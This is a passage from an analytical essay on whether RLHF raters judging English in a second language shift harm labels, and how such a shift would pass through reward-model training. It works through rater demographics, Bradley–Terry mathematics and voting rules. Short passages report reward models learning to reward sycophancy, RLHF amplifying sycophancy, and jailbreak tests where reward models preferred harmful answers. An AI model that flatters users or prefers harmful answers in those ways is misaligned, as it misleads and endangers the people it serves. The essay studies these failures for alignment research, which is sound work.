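A shift of 5 or 10 points would matter to a developer only if many raters worked in a second language. Premise 4 is that they do, and under conditions where the foreign-language effect operates. The best public figures on raters' origins are several years old and cover a few dozen people. It is even harder to judge whether the conditions are right for the effect, because English isn't quite a foreign language in several of the countries raters come from.

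### Early rating teams

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the people who rated responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about 5% each were from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Those percentages fit a total of 18 people, with one person from each of the last seven countries. OpenAI estimated that at least 96% of the text in its dataset was English.

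If only the Americans and the Canadian grew up speaking English, 14 of the 18 were working in L2. That is the strongest public evidence for premise 4 from any leading laboratory, but other early projects had very different teams. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, compared where the raters lived in five of them:

| Project | People with data | United States | United Kingdom | Philippines | Bangladesh | Elsewhere |
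| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 60% | 7% | 7% | 0% | 27% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 17% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 39% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, adversarial testing (2022) | 115 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepMind, dialogue assistant (2022) | 533 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

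Everyone on three of the five teams lived in English-speaking countries, so the share of raters working in a second language may have ranged from almost none to more than three quarters.

Country is a poor stand-in for language, though. The InstructGPT row gives nationalities, because that is what OpenAI's survey asked for, and nationality can differ greatly from residence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's summaries project, reports that 30% of respondents were Filipino but only 7%, which must have been one person, lived in the Philippines. A Filipino who has settled in California probably uses English in shops and with neighbours as well as at work. Some of the raters in the United States presumably grew up speaking Spanish or Chinese.

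### What companies disclose now

Disclosure hasn't improved since. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies averaged 40 points out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, significantly fewer than the year before. The index covers much more than raters, but it has included data labour from the start. For example, one question in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for this work.

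No leading laboratory appears to publish its raters' native languages, how well they know English, or what share of its ratings they make in a second language. Anthropic's system card lists the kinds of work people do for it through data platforms, but not who those people are. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate the share of ratings that premise 4 is about.

Reports on the workers show where the industry hires. Good internet access and widespread English helped make Kenya a hub for this work, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). More than 1,000 people there lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi company Sama. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that scores working conditions, drew on research in the Philippines to assess Appen, one of the best-known annotation companies. The Pulitzer Center describes hundreds and sometimes thousands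 of LinkedIn postings in South Africa for "AI tutors" or "AI trainers" from one platform, Mindrift. Some of the work is also done in the United States, where the union CWA has documented poor conditions among data workers.

These reports mostly concern pay and health. WageIndicator's survey of 57 Kenyan data workers covers age, education, income and exhaustion, but doesn't break down the results by first language. It also doesn't separate people who rate text from those who label photographs or video, for whom the foreign-language effect hardly arises.

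Kirk and colleagues counted 111,572 people on the recruitment platform Prolific in late 2023 who said they were fluent in English. About 74% lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Only 196 lived in Asia outside Israel, and every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Researchers have used Prolific for several of the best experiments on second-language judgment, including the one in which Germans labelled hateful comments. Its second-language readers are mostly Europeans, so those experiments could hardly have included raters in Manila or Nairobi.

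### Datasets that record language

Kirk and colleagues' dataset, PRISM, is among the few that record how well raters know the language they work in. They had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and score the replies from "terrible" to "perfect". Many of the conversations were about the person's values or a controversial topic, where using a foreign language might affect judgment. About 99% of the text is in English.

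| English level | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speaker | 886 | 59.1% |
| Fluent | 405 | 27.0% |
| Advanced | 160 | 10.7% |
| Intermediate | 42 | 2.8% |
| Basic | 7 | 0.5% |

Of these 1,500 raters, 41% worked in a second language, and the share was almost the same among the 530 who returned for *PRISM-X* (2026). But 92% of the non-native speakers called their English fluent or advanced, and none of the 1,500 lived in Kenya, India or the Philippines.

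The table also casts doubt on a common way of checking raters' English. Kirk and colleagues recruited only people who had listed themselves as fluent in English on Prolific, yet 209 of the 614 non-native speakers then described their English as less than fluent. Abercrombie and colleagues used only the same kind of filter to check the English of the German participants in their experiment.

Community Alignment, the largest recent preference dataset, contains almost no ratings by people reading in a second language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In every country but India, the researchers confirmed that raters were native speakers of the language they judged. In India,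 they assigned each person to Hindi or English, whichever that person knew better.

Everyone still read the instructions in English, had to pass an English screening, and wrote any explanations in English so that managers could check them. An Italian rater might therefore compare four Italian replies and then have to justify the choice in English. One of the German framing experiments suggests that mixing languages in this way might matter, but nobody seems to have tested its effect on ratings. Zhang and colleagues warn that the English requirement may have kept out people with less education, and that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

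The dataset is also about everyday preferences. The researchers excluded hate speech, politics and mental health when they generated its ready-made prompts, so it can't show who labels harm.

### Bilingual raters

Two safety projects did recruit people for their command of two languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark covering six Asian countries and eight languages. Its prompts pair a short question with a picture, and raters judged whether a model's reply was safe and, separately, whether it was culturally appropriate. One prompt pairs "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. This is physically harmless, but a clock is a taboo present in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three people rated each reply, and all had to be fully bilingual in English and the local language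 and to have lived in the country.

Raters agreed almost perfectly on the English prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and only moderately on the Korean ones (about 0.5). This difference can't by itself show that reading in L2 makes people's ratings more uniform, because the raters and the prompts differed along with the language. Nine people from a commercial vendor rated the English prompts, while nine researchers who worked on the project rated the Korean ones, some of which had been rewritten to bring out local meanings.

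Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, came closer to a real comparison, though for another purpose. They trained a safety classifier for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples that AI models had labelled, and used people only to check the result. For each of 16 languages, Prolific workers who knew the language reviewed 50 items. Three people judged each item, and each labelled both the English original and the translation as harmful or safe.

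The majority labels for the two versions agreed with an alpha of 0.94. With about equal numbers of harmful and safe items, that means they differed on roughly 3% of items, or one or two out of 50 in each language. This is weaker evidence against a large foreign-language effect than it would be if people had judged the versions independently. They judged them together, after scoring how faithful the translation was, and someone who has just called two sentences equivalent will hesitate to call one harmful and the other safe. Kumar and colleagues also selected workers for proficiency, so some may have been native speakers of English, or of neither language.

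### English in Kenya, India and the Philippines

English is the hardest case for premise 4 in the countries that come up most often in accounts of data work. Most Kenyans, Indians and Filipinos who speak English learned it at school, as Geipel and colleagues' definition of a foreign language requires, but they also live in countries whose institutions operate partly in English. Kenyan schools switch to English as the main language of teaching after the first few years, so a graduate in Nairobi may have taken all her important exams in it. Philippine schools have long taught mathematics and science in English, and the higher courts of all three countries use it.

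Experience with English also varies a great deal within each country, and a form that asks for nationality doesn't record this. One child in Bangalore attends an English-medium school from the age of four and watches English cartoons at home. Another, in a village a few hours away, starts English as a school subject at ten and first uses it daily in a job.

Even when asked, a rater may not be able to name a single native language. *GENDIS*, a 2026 dataset of YouTube comments about gender, had three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, and lists the Kenyan team's languages as English, Swahili, Sheng, Kikuyu, Kamba and Luo. Someone on such a team might speak Kikuyu with her grandparents and Sheng, an urban mixture of Swahili and English, with her friends. English would then be the third or fourth language she learned, but her main language for writing. Parrish and colleagues reasonably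 treat Indian English as a local language with its own four raters, but they report those raters' ages, religions and locations and not what they spoke as children.

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) asked 124 people who wrote prompts for language models about their native language, their level of English and how often they used English. They also asked native English speakers how they had learned the language, to distinguish between those who learned it from speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States and those who grew up with it elsewhere. A rating company could keep better records by adding the same questions to its registration form.

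Experiments with speakers of Chagga and Swahili, of Italian and Venetian, and of Hindi and English had conflicting results. For a rater in Manila, whether anyone has ever threatened or insulted her in English may affect her judgments of harm more than whether English is a foreign language to her.

The InstructGPT rating team had six people from countries where English is an official language (the Philippines, India and Zimbabwe), eight from countries where it isn't, and four from the United States and Canada. Counting the first six as second-language (L2) raters raises the L2 share from 44% to 78%, but the experiments apply least to them. Even the other eight had been hired to work in English, and four of them came from Bangladesh, where universities and higher courts use English widely.

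In other respects, the raters are fairly similar to the students whom psychologists test. About three quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The Kenyan data workers were about 27 on average, and most had bachelor's degrees. The main difference is that the raters have more experience with the language. Few of the students in Costa and colleagues' first experiment read their L2 well enough to hold a job rating text in it.

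The first half of premise 4 is therefore plausible, at least for some projects, but the second half is unproven. Many people have probably rated English text in a second language, but few of them resemble the classroom learners in whom the moral effect is clearest. The Mandarin speakers who found illnesses less bad in English are a better match because they lived and worked in English, so a shift in severity ratings is the most realistic concern.

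### Guidelines and fatigue

A student who reads one dilemma for a psychologist gets no instructions on what counts as wrong, whereas a safety rater often gets several pages. OpenAI's guidelines for evaluating InstructGPT listed "abusive, threatening, or offensive language" among the things a harmless reply should avoid. The rater in Manila would learn from them that a threat counts as harmful, but she would still have to recognize "you will regret it if this goes on" as a threat. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the judgment again depended on their own feelings.

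OpenAI also selected raters who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement. This would exclude people whose judgment in English differed greatly from the researchers', but not those whose judgment shifted modestly. Someone who would otherwise agree on 90% of the items could disagree on another 10% and still pass at 80%.

Other projects deliberately leave out such controls. Zhang and colleagues told raters to rely solely on their own opinions, and Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply. That suits research on what people value, but it leaves more room for any effect of language. The priorities in the instructions also matter. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, but it reversed the order for the final evaluation. Because of that change,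 a rater who found threats in English mild would have distorted the training data less than the evaluation.

Nadarevic and colleagues suspect that repetition might weaken the foreign-language effect. Half of the Community Alignment raters made at least 67 comparisons, and one completed 249 conversations. But rating work is more varied than a series of trolley dilemmas. About a third of the InstructGPT respondents agreed that their task was repetitive, and slightly more disagreed.

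Long hours and time pressure should work the other way, by making L2 reading harder. Some of the Kenyan men reported 229 paid hours in a month, and six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. The survey took place during mass layoffs and people chose whether to take part, so these figures may not be typical. Paying by the task also rewards speed, and the Kenyan association of data labellers described a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. A tired rater who skims is more likely to miss an implied threat than a swearword. Her labels would then look more lenient even though her moral judgment hadn't changed.

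The effect of disturbing material is harder to predict. A 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Casilli (2025), in *New Report by AFP*, reproduces an investigation that describes workers sorting thousands of crime-scene images so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports. People who see such material every day may stop reacting to ordinary insults in any language, which would shrink the gap between L1 and L2. They might instead become more sensitive, or find the work easier to bear in English. The two companies that supplied most of the Pluralis raters try to limit the strain, one by letting people withdraw from sensitive work and the other by rotating tasks and restricting screen time. Nobody seems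 to have tested how the effects of any of these conditions vary with the language of the task.

### People and model graders

As of 2026, AI models make many of the judgments that crowds of raters once made, but no laboratory publishes the proportion. Public projects give some idea of it. For PolyGuard, people judged 800 items in two languages, producing about 4,800 labels, while models labelled 1.91 million training examples. Companies still use human raters, as the size of Anthropic's contractor workforce shows.

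Some of the remaining work has moved to doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists, whom developers hire to write difficult questions and grade the answers. The company that supplied the Community Alignment raters paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, while the Indian annotators for *GENDIS* earned about $4.40 a day. A specialist who checks a drug dose or a proof mostly judges whether it is correct, so the growth of expert rating probably reduces the share of human ratings that the foreign-language effect could influence, even where the experts are not native speakers.

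People still do much of the work of deciding what the models' judgments should match. Parrish and colleagues used their bilingual raters' labels as the standard for an automatic judge. They put examples of the labels into the judge's instructions, had software revise those instructions repeatedly, and measured how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the human ones. The finished judge can then assess far more replies than the raters ever read. (Its own verdicts may also depend on the language of the text.)

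This division of labour can give a small group of people a great deal of influence. The Indian part of Pluralis relied on 12 raters, four each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. If the four who worked in English rated threats as milder than they would have in their first languages, whatever those were, a judge that matched them perfectly would reproduce their milder ratings.

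## What a language shift does to labels and reward models

Premise 5 is that a shift in raters' judgments survives when developers pool the labels and train a model on them. Whether it survives depends largely on the type of label. Equal leniency towards two replies cancels out when raters compare them, but it can change a label from "harmful" to "safe" when raters score each reply against a cut-off. Nobody seems to have trained reward models on labels that the same people gave in their first and second languages, so the evidence consists of mathematics, worked examples and studies of other rater biases.

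### What a comparison records

The usual way to train a reward model on comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. Each reply has a number, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of −1 gives 27%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so if 73% of raters prefer the polite complaint to the note with the threat, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the gap is 1.

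Developers don't know the rewards, so they look for the ones that make the raters' choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty for one comparison as

log(1 + e^−(*r*_winner − *r*_loser)).

The penalty is 0.31 if the model gives the winner a reward 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if the reward is 1 lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty.

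Both formulas contain only the gap, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point separately, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and chose it so that the raters' own written replies scored 0 on average.

The effect of a language shift on comparisons therefore depends on what it does to the gap. The table uses invented rewards for the two notes to the neighbour:

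| How raters see the notes | Threatening note | Polite complaint | Gap | Prefer the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In L1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| In L2, more lenient towards both | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| In L2, with a compressed scale | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 65% |
| In L2, more lenient towards the threat only | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 45% |

Equal leniency toward both replies doesn't change the difference between their scores. Compressing the scores shrinks the reward model's margin in favor of the complaint but can't reverse the order. Only a shift that differs between the two replies can reverse it.

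Such a shift is plausible. The studies of wrongdoing and offensive words suggest that second-language readers underrate threats and overrate insults. If they do, both errors would push a rater comparing "you will regret it if this goes on" with "turn it down, you idiot" toward judging the insult as worse.

Compression is also less safe than the table suggests, because raters usually weigh harm against usefulness. Suppose reply A cites the local noise rules and ends with the threat, while reply B is polite but vague. In L1, a rater gives A 7 points for usefulness and subtracts 4 for harm, leaving 3. B gets 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and wins. If all harm seems 60% as bad in L2, A gets 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 and B gets 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2, so A wins. The rater still thinks A is more harmful, but A's extra harm no longer outweighs its extra usefulness.

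### Scores with a cut-off

Leniency doesn't cancel out when raters score one text at a time. Suppose a project labels a message harmful if its average severity is 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5. If raters are 0.4 points more lenient in L2, a message that would have averaged 3.2 in L1 averages 2.8 in L2 and isn't labeled harmful. The same happens to every message that would have averaged between 3.0 and 3.4 in L1. If average severity were spread evenly across the scale, that would be one message in ten.

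*SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Southeast Asia, uses such cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.66 to convert harmfulness scores between 0 and 1 into "safe", "sensitive" and "harmful". Those scores come from a model, but labels based on human scores would depend on the cut-offs just as much. If raters' scores fell by 0.11, equivalent to the 11-point drop out of 100 when Mandarin speakers judged illnesses in English, everything between 0.66 and 0.77 would change from "harmful" to "sensitive".

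A developer can also tune the cut-off. When a benchmark provides a separate set of labelled examples, *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) tests safety classifiers using the cut-off that best reproduces those labels. This would undo uniform leniency in the scores, unless the people who labelled the examples were lenient in the same way. The handling of borderline cases may matter more than any language shift, though. One classifier in these tests has a middle category, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

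Leniency can also affect comparisons if a developer builds them from separate scores. For example, a panel working in L2 might give reply A a severity of 2.8, when it would have given 3.2 in L1. If a panel working in L1 gives reply B a 3.0, A looks safer than B. The leniency would have cancelled out if the same people had scored both replies.

Subtracting a constant from each group's scores may not fix this. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, compared how groups of ordinary raters scored the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4, using trained raters' safe-or-unsafe labels as a reference. East Asian and Latinx raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did, but their finer distinctions matched the reference less well. Among East Asian raters, the chance that trained raters had called an image unsafe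 didn't consistently rise as scores went from 1 to 3. The study didn't examine language, but if working in L2 changes how people use the middle of a scale, no single correction would recover the scores they would have given in L1.

### A mixed pool of raters

Most projects that employ second-language raters probably employ native speakers too. To see what happens when a developer pools their labels, suppose that 48% of native raters accept a certain reply, meaning that they prefer it to a refusal. Suppose also that working in L2 multiplies the odds of accepting it by 1.34, the average effect in the largest meta-analysis of dilemmas and risky choices. (Nobody has measured this figure for ratings of text, so it only serves as an illustration.)

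- In L1, the odds of accepting are 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.923.
- In L2, they are 0.923 × 1.34 = 1.237, which is a share of 1.237 / 2.237 = 55.3%.
- In a pool with equal numbers of both, the share is halfway between 48% and 55.3%, or 51.6%.

A reward model trained only on the native raters' labels would score the refusal higher than the reply, but one trained on the mixed pool's labels would score the reply higher.

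If only 20% of native raters accept a reply, the odds of acceptance rise from 0.25 to 0.335 in a second language, so 25.1% of second-language raters accept it. The mixed pool accepts it 22.5% of the time, and the majority label is still a rejection.

| Accept, native raters | Accept, L2 raters | Accept, mixed pool | Reward gap, native raters | Reward gap, mixed pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
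| 48% | 55.3% | 51.6% | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| 20% | 25.1% | 22.5% | −1.39 | −1.23 |

The reward gap moves by about 0.15 in both cases, roughly half the logarithm of 1.34. The first preference flips only because it was almost a tie. With this odds ratio and an equal mix of native and L2 raters, a preference flips only if between 46.3% and 50% of native raters accept the reply. If everyone works in L2, the range widens to between 42.7% and 50%. If native acceptance rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across replies, the mixed pool would flip fewer than 4% of preferences.

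The real proportion is hard to estimate. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If acceptance varied evenly, as in this example, two raters would agree only 67% of the time, so the InstructGPT comparisons were less contested on average. But an average of 72.6% could come from a mix of many obvious cases and a large cluster of near-ties. Safety projects also often seek out borderline material.

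The pooled figure of 51.6% also describes neither group. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar point about raters who use a 0-to-100 scale differently. A reward model trained on all of them together fits an average rater who matches none of them.

### How training enlarges a small gap

A reward gap of 0.07 sounds too small to matter, but reinforcement learning can enlarge its effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model gives reply A instead of reply B by

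e^(gap / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to trace how a shift caused by stress would affect a model's behaviour.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model begins equally likely to give the reply or the refusal. After training, it gives the reply 31% of the time with the native raters' gap of −0.08 and 66% of the time with the mixed pool's gap of +0.07. For the reply that 20% of native raters accept, the shift multiplies the odds by more than four, but the model still gives that reply less than once in 100,000 times. The danger is therefore mostly in close cases, where the reward model scores the reply and the refusal almost equally but training still pushes the model hard towards one.

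Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and a reward model doesn't fit each pair separately. If raters lean toward one response in a single pair, the model changes little unless they lean the same way across many similar pairs, as they would if language caused the lean.

An experiment with artificial bias shows how strong the effect can be. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to replies, using first names that signalled a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured one kind of name, and trained a language model directly on their choices. The model used both kinds of name equally often before training, but afterwards it gave the favoured kind a probability of 96%.

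The planted bias was about 1.0 in log odds, while an odds ratio of 1.34 is only 0.29. If the effect on log odds is proportional to the bias, a bias of 0.29 shared by all the annotators would have raised the favoured names from 50% to about 72%. This extrapolation is rough, and a signature is easier for a model to pick up than a veiled threat, but the result makes it less likely that a shift of this size would disappear in training.

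How much training increases a behaviour also depends on how often the starting model produces it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any behaviour that raters favour. Under light training, the increase is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of replies that already show the behaviour. If half of a model's notes to neighbours contain a veiled threat, this product is 0.25. If one in a thousand does, it is about 0.001, so a small bias towards threats would add very few.

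### More raters and majority votes

If a developer keeps only the majority answer of three raters, and each independently accepts a reply with probability *p*, the majority accepts it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table applies this formula to the reply that 48% of native raters accept, and adds larger panels for comparison. Each member of a mixed panel is equally likely to work in L1 or L2.

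| Raters per item | Majority accepts, all in L1 | Majority accepts, mixed | Majority accepts, all in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 52.5% | 57.9% |
| 101 | 34% | 63% | 86% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 85% | over 99.9% |

Three-person votes widen the gap between an L1 panel and an L2 panel from 7 percentage points to 11. The reply that 20% of native raters accept wins a majority 10.4% of the time in an L1 panel, 13.0% in a mixed panel and 15.7% in an L2 panel, so again its most likely label does not change.

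Bigger panels don't help because they remove only the part of the error that differs from rater to rater. If a fraction *f* of the raters works in L2, and doing so changes their acceptance by δ, then the share who accept is

*p* + *f* × δ + noise.

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, from a typical size of 5 points with 100 raters to half a point with 10,000. But *f* × δ stays at 3.6 points in the mixed pool, however many raters the developer hires.

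Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 may provide only as much information as 48 independent raters if a tenth of the variation in their answers lies between groups. This clustering raises the typical noise from 1.6 points to about 7 without making the shift larger, so a developer could easily miss a shift of 3.6 points even with 1,000 raters.

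### Topics and vendors

So far we have assumed that the share of second-language raters is the same for every item. If the share varies by topic, a reward model can learn different standards for different topics, because its input includes the prompt as well as the reply.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset in which raters' locations do vary a lot by topic, even among questions in English. For general questions, 89% of the raters lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. For coding questions, only 36% did, and there were large groups in India and Egypt. If we crudely assume that everyone outside those six countries worked in a second language, the odds ratio of 1.34 implies that a reply accepted by 48% of native raters would be accepted by about 49% of the general raters and 53% of the coding raters.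 The reward model could then learn to favour a certain kind of blunt reply in conversations about code and to disfavour it elsewhere.

A foreign language is least likely to matter for topics such as code, and Wang and colleagues removed unsafe material from the dataset. It would be more worrying if a developer sent examples of harassment to one vendor and examples of medical advice to another.

Vendors may also train their raters to use the scale differently. The English-language raters for this dataset came from one company and tended to call one reply clearly better. The raters for 13 other languages came from another company and more often judged the two replies nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have encouraged strong judgments, or that the second group's prompts may have been easier. If a developer uses the strength of each judgment in training, a habit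 of giving near-ties has much the same effect as compression.

Some evidence suggests that differences between groups of raters carry over to the models trained on their labels. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English data and another on the multilingual data, starting from the same language model. When the right and wrong answers were both short, each model picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 60% for the English-trained model but only to 78% for the multilingual one. The vendors, languages and prompts all differed, so any of them could be the cause. The Wikipedia study, in which classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels caught fewer personal attacks, comes closer to testing premise 5 because native and non-native speakers labelled the same comments.

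### Guidelines and quality checks

Clear instructions can reduce the shift. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when OpenAI's instructions were vague, raters relied on their own backgrounds. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers broke the desired behaviour down into simple true-or-false statements, such as that a reply contains a short apology, and had a model check them. Human raters could answer similarly specific questions. The answer to "Does the note warn of consequences if the neighbour doesn't comply?" depends less on how menacing English feels to the rater than the answer to "How harmful is this note?" does. However, such questions only cover harms that somebody has thought to ask about.

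Developers can also train a reward model on such a list of features, so that it learns only how much weight to give each one. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), this makes it harder for the model to pick up biases that depend on anything missing from the list, and lets a developer inspect the weights. But one such model still learned to reward sycophancy from another AI model's preferences, even though the written principles behind those preferences discouraged it. The researchers then tried a version in which bad features could never get a positive weight. That rule would stop a reward model from rewarding threats, but it wouldn't correct a penalty that is too small because the raters found threats mild.

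Some tie-breaking rules could turn compression into a reversal. Wang and colleagues gave their raters no option for a tie and told them to lean towards the shorter reply if the two seemed equal. A rater who sees a clear difference between the threatening note and the polite complaint in L1, but hardly any in L2, would then choose the shorter one in L2. If the threat is usually shorter, the reward model will learn to score threats higher.

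Filtering out unusual answers can reduce a shift or increase it, depending on which group is larger. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed most. If two native raters call the polite complaint "better" (2 points) and three second-language raters call it "slightly better" (1 point), the average of all five is 1.4, but the filter drops the two native raters' judgments and leaves an average of 1. With three native raters and two second-language raters, it would drop the second-language judgments and leave an average of 2.

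A shared shift can even raise agreement between raters slightly. Two raters agree 50.1% of the time when 48% of the panel accepts a reply, and 50.6% of the time when 55.3% does. OpenAI instead tested its reward models on raters whose choices it had left out of training. The models predicted those choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data. This is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. But all the raters belonged to the same team, so a shift that most of them shared wouldn't have made the predictions worse.

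### Language as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides a general theory of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's data. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, mood or instructions, and the language a rater works in fits the definition well. The data include the prompt, the two replies and the winner, but not whether the rater grew up speaking English.

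Bradley–Terry training provably ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count if data is unlimited, all pairs are equally frequent and the model can give any reply any reward. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another reply.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Once training has found the best-fitting rewards, the average win rate the model predicts for each reply must equal the reply's actual average win rate, since otherwise changing the reply's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply with the higher reward must also win more often on average.

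This can produce surprising results with a mixed pool. Suppose there are three possible answers to the man with the noisy neighbour: the threatening note, the polite complaint and a refusal to help. Everyone who works in L1 ranks them complaint, refusal, threat. Everyone who works in L2 takes the threat for harmless firmness and ranks them threat, complaint, refusal. (These rankings are invented and much more uniform than real ones.) If 40% of the raters work in L2:

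- The threat beats each of the others 40% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.40.
- The complaint beats the threat 60% of the time and the refusal always, which averages 0.80.
- The refusal beats the threat 60% of the time and the complaint never, which averages 0.30.

The reward model therefore ranks the threat above the refusal, although 60% of the raters prefer the refusal to the threat.

If the developer first replaces each set of votes with the majority's choice, the result follows a different rule, as Halpern and colleagues explain. The Copeland rule ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The two rules respond differently as the share of second-language raters grows:

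| Share working in L2 | Trained on individual votes (Borda) | Trained on majority votes (Copeland) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 33% | Complaint, refusal, threat | Complaint, refusal, threat |
| 33% to 50% | Complaint, threat, refusal | Complaint, refusal, threat |
| 50% to 67% | Complaint, threat, refusal | Threat, complaint, refusal |
| Over 67% | Threat, complaint, refusal | Threat, complaint, refusal |

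With individual votes, a sizeable minority of L2 raters can change part of the ranking, but the threat ranks first only when two thirds of the raters work in L2. If majority votes are used instead, L2 raters have no influence until they become the majority, and then the whole ranking matches theirs.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose native raters would give the threat −10 points, the refusal 0 and the complaint 1, while second-language raters would give them 2, 0 and 1. If 40% of raters work in their second language, the threat averages −5.2, but the Borda count still ranks it above the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone. Training on the scores themselves would recover it, but uniform leniency affects scores, while it cancels out in comparisons. Neither type of label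 therefore avoids every problem caused by a language shift.

They also find that hidden context does not harm the ranking when it scatters the scores of all replies in the same way, like random noise, because the Borda count and the average score then generally agree. Judging in a second language would fit this case if it only made raters less consistent, but not if it made threats in particular seem milder.

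Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the theory's consequences using a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The third model's training data didn't show which instructions the rater had followed for each choice. Language should have a much smaller effect, because one person's judgments in two languages are likely to differ far less than judgments made under two sets of instructions.

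A developer would find it difficult to discover the role of language from the votes if nobody recorded which language each rater works in. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that choices between two replies aren't enough to identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more replies.

Even with complete records, a developer can't measure a bias that all raters share. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how much each rater favours some feature relative to the other raters, if their work overlaps enough, but not how much they all favour it. If everyone overrates threatening notes by 0.3, the votes look the same as if those notes really were 0.3 better. When native and second-language raters judge the same pairs, a developer can estimate how far apart the two groups are, but not which of them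 is right about the threat.

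## Which judgment should a value learner follow

Even if working in English shifts a rater's labels and the shift survives training, that may not make the model worse. If people judged harm more accurately in a second language, the shift would improve the model. Premise 6, that the result is a worse account of human values, therefore depends on whether a rater's first-language or second-language judgment deserves more weight.

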